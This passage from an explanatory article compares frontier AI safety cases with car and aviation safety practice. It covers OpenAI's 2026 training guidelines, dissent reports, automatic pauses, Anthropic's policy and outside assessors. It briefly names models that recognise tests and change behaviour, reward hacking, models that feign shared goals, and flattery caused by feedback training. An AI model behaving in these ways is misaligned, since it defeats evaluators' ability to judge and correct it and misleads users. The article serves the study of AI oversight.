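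Training is a third source of evidence. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for researchers to track whether a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The guidelines also cover reward hacking, one of the problems the car documents barely address. AI agents look for and repair faulty training tasks that a model could exploit for a high score.

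### Building the argument before the model is finished

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it confirm only part of the argument. Many frontier safety cases begin when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because nobody has found it doing anything seriously harmful. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to start before training, with decisions such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, and to continue until the developer retires the model.

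They illustrate this with a safety case for two hazardous events: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the weapons hazard, the developer records that it cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, that training on human feedback reduces the remaining risk but can be circumvented, and that another safeguard reduces the risk further. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, including a greater tendency to flatter users, which is a side effect of training on human feedback.

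This would make omissions easier to spot, but Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. An engineer can calculate how a thicker turbine blade will affect strength, but a developer who filters the training data usually has to train the model and test it to find out the effect. This brings back the problem that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

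Some critics, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, would rather do without the safety case. Greenblatt has argued that it has bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. They accept that a case which merely confirms a decision, which engineers call "paper safety", is worthless. This narrows the disagreement to whether companies under commercial pressure will write proper safety cases.

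OpenAI's 2026 guidelines partly address the criticism. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the complexity of new capabilities makes such cases harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

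In the process 卜 describes, the documentation must cover how the model is trained, contained and monitored. A colleague who did not help draft it then writes a dissent report identifying weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

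Several of these measures have counterparts in car safety. The dissent report resembles a countercase, and the automatic pause resembles an SPI with a fixed response. The pause is stricter in one respect than UL 4600, which lets a company decide how to respond to a violation. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and its own executives hold the vetoes.

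Anthropic had made a similar commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company plans, quotes the 2025 version as promising an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Like UL 4600, the commitment leaves open what counts as acceptable. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and METR, an independent evaluator, had reviewed some of them by April 2026.

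Feakins and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels with the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) in ISO 26262. All three match stricter safeguards to greater danger, but carmakers share one standard for assigning an ASIL, while each AI developer writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

Laws have begun to add some common ground. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, ties the company's assessment of catastrophic risks to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. It also draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Khlaaf had warned in 2023, citing the draft of that standard as an example, that managing an organisation's risks is different from assessing a system's hazards; a company can have excellent procedures and still be wrong about what its model will do.

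In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. DeepMind's reviewers had to work mostly from published documents. Better access should make it easier to find a weak premise before a model is in use, but OpenAI's leaders, not the assessors, hold the vetoes that 卜 describes.
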